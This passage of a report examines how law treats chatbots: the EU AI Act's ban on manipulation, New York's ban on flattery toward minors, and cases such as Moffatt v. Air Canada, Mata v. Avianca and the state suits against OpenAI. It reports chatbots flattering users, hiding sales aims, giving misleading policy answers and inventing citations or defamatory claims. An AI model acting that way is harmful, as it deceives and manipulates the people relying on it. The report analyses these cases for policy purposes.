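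The AI Act's ban on manipulation is different because a company can't escape it by adding a label. Since February 2025, *Article 5* has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" under certain conditions. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that all the conditions must be met. The system must materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The distortion can be an effect of the system rather than its objective. According to *Chapter II*, an online guide to the act, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

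The harm condition excludes a lot of ordinary selling from the ban. The chatbot that sold e-books concealed its aim, but buying a different $7 novel is hardly significant harm. A chatbot that hid the fees on a pension would be more likely to meet the condition. *Recital 29*, part of the act's preamble, adds that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law aren't manipulative in themselves.

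The Digital Omnibus added bans on sexual images of people made without their consent and on child sexual abuse material, but didn't change the ban on manipulation.

### New York bans flattery for minors

Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that most new American AI rules come from the states, with Congress doing little to regulate the technology. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

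The New York State Senate bill *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bans 12 kinds of unsafe feature, including "flattery or sycophancy", suggestions that the chatbot is human, and encouragement to keep conversations secret. It also bars chatbots from using personal information that a minor gave them more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the bill as an example of legislation on warning labels, but it doesn't require them.

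The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, not just companion apps. It exempts narrow tools, such as customer service bots that can't discuss anything else. A company may offer the listed features only to people it has established are adults, and it can't just take their word for it. Adults who refuse an age check should therefore get the same restricted chatbot as minors.

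S9051B doesn't define flattery, and the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed disagreed about where sycophancy begins. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection and AI, told Levy that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

It is also unclear how courts would count violations, each of which can carry a penalty of up to $25,000. Suppose a million minors each receive ten replies a day and one reply in 1,000 is flattering. If each of those 10,000 flattering replies counted as a separate violation, penalties could theoretically reach $250 million a day. A court might instead treat the chatbot's tendency to flatter as a single unlawful feature.

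A California law signed in September 2026 instead requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children every year, publish the results and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). The state's new measures also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Audits could find problems that users can't see in their own conversations, but they will help only if auditors test for the right ones.

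### Air Canada had to honour its chatbot's mistake

Courts have also had to decide who pays when a chatbot is wrong. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement discounts after a grandmother died in November 2022. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. Moffatt bought full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the refund within that period.

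Air Canada refused the refund because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to another page on the site that stated this policy correctly. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used misleading words, but the airline still wouldn't pay.

Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, so the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told customers.

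Air Canada was liable despite the correct page on its site because it couldn't explain why customers should trust one part of the site more than another, or check one against the other. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. It awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

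This reasoning fits the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, in which most participants never opened any of the chatbot's sources. A company therefore can't assume that a link will correct a wrong answer.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't depend on a notice that the chatbot could make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from this and other cases that disclosure gives companies only limited protection. But a company with a prominent warning could still argue that its customer should have checked.

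### The same warning can protect a company and condemn a lawyer

ChatGPT's warnings about errors helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in Georgia. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because the warnings meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. The journalist also had good reasons to doubt the answer and soon established that it was false, so the case is weak evidence about how ordinary users respond to a warning.

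Lawyers, by contrast, have a professional duty to check the citations they file. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over fake court decisions that ChatGPT had generated. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the answer was yes. The judge found nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file. The lawyers had also made matters worse by standing by the cases after the court questioned them.

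Blanchard and colleagues describe a Canadian child custody dispute, *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), in which the court ordered a lawyer to pay costs and review all their files after ChatGPT invented citations. They also cite a public database that listed 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings worldwide by May 2026. These cases show that neither warnings nor well-publicised fines have ended the problem, even among people whose careers depend on accurate citations. The total doesn't measure how often lawyers make this mistake, because nobody knows how many use chatbots and check properly.

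Regulators can also penalise companies for overselling a chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues report that the US Federal Trade Commission penalised DoNotPay $193,000 for marketing its chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer.

### Claims that companies failed to warn users

In a failure-to-warn claim, a plaintiff argues that a company should have told users about a danger it knew or should have known about. Megan Garcia made this claim, among others, against Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The app already carried a notice that everything its characters said was made up. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what an adequate warning would have been.

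OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits and a growing number from governments, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the eight states accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and of failing to adequately disclose known risks. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties and damages. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. The eight states' suits are less than two months old, and their allegations are unproven.

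Research on warnings could make failure-to-warn claims harder to win. Plaintiffs often have to show that a proper warning would have prevented the harm, although some US courts presume that people would have followed it. A company could cite the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues to argue that a notice about flattery would have changed nothing. The same evidence would help a plaintiff who claims the design was defective, because it suggests the company couldn't have solved the problem with a notice.

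### How the legal duties compare with the evidence

| Duty | Examples | What experiments have found |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the system is AI | Article 50(1), SB 243, New York's reminder rule | No detectable reduction in flattery's influence or in political persuasion |
| Warn about limits | SB 243's notice about minors | Error notices had mixed effects; flattery banners lowered trust, with no detectable effect on how people judged their own conduct |
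| Label advertising | EU and US consumer law | The "Sponsored" label removed about a sixth of the chatbot's influence, which could be chance |
| Avoid manipulation or banned features | Article 5(1)(a), S9051B | Instructions can make a model less sycophantic or less persuasive, but nobody has tested the effect of these laws |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's detailed disclosure worked better than any of these notices, but none of these laws requires a company to show users the chatbot's instructions. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it could disclose the aim of the instructions without the full text, for example by saying that the chatbot is instructed to recommend the company's own products and not to mention cheaper ones.

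### Why disclose the AI at all?

People may have good reasons to want to know they are talking to a machine, even if knowing doesn't change how much it persuades them. Someone might be happy to ask a chatbot about a train but want to talk to a person about a miscarriage. An experiment that measures only persuasion will miss this benefit of telling people.

People are also likely to misjudge more often whether they are dealing with a human or an AI as AI systems make phone calls and write to strangers. Many people already misjudged who wrote the unlabelled message in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. A notice also makes it harder for a company to pretend afterwards that a customer had spoken to a human. Regulators can check whether a notice appears far more easily than whether a reply was manipulative.

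Repeated reminders are harder to defend. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo object that reminding isolated people that their companion isn't human could distress them, since they may find comfort in it. They also point out that some people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge them or gossip, so reminders meant to weaken these users' attachment might strengthen it.

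The evidence for distress is indirect. In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that people felt less heard by a message when they learned an AI had written it. This suggests a label can take away some comfort. But in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the "This chatbot is AI" banner had no detectable effect on how understood people felt, probably because they already knew they were talking to an AI. Neither study followed the people the objection concerns, who are lonely and have used a companion for months. A trial could vary how often such users see a reminder and measure their distress and time spent chatting, with support available for anyone who reacts badly.

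### Inform users or change the chatbot?

Ibrahim and colleagues worry that labels offer "a false sense of protection" and would rather change the model. Changing the model protects people who never read notices, including children, and doesn't require them to recognise flattery while they are enjoying it. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) supported New York's ban for a similar reason, arguing that it would make AI safer for children by holding companies accountable for unsafe features.

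Opponents argue that a ban can remove useful things along with harmful ones. The Business Council, a New York business group, warned in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, its response to an earlier version of the bill, that the definitions would cover educational and research tools. The final law has exceptions for narrow research and business tools, but its limit on memory could still stop a general chatbot from recalling that a pupil is dyslexic. Conlon and Schwardmann's results also suggest some caution, since their ordinary chatbot was sycophantic but still improved people's answers.

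Another objection is that a government ban on flattery would overrule some adults who value a chatbot's validation. But leaving the decision to users works only if they can see what they are choosing. A company could make the choice clearer by offering a frank version and a supportive one, with examples of how each would answer the same question.

New York's law will let researchers test a ban as an alternative to labels. From January 2027, they could compare teenagers in New York with teenagers in a state without such a ban, before and after the law takes effect. If the chatbots become less flattering but teenagers switch to services that ignore the law, researchers who test only the chatbots would not detect the switch.
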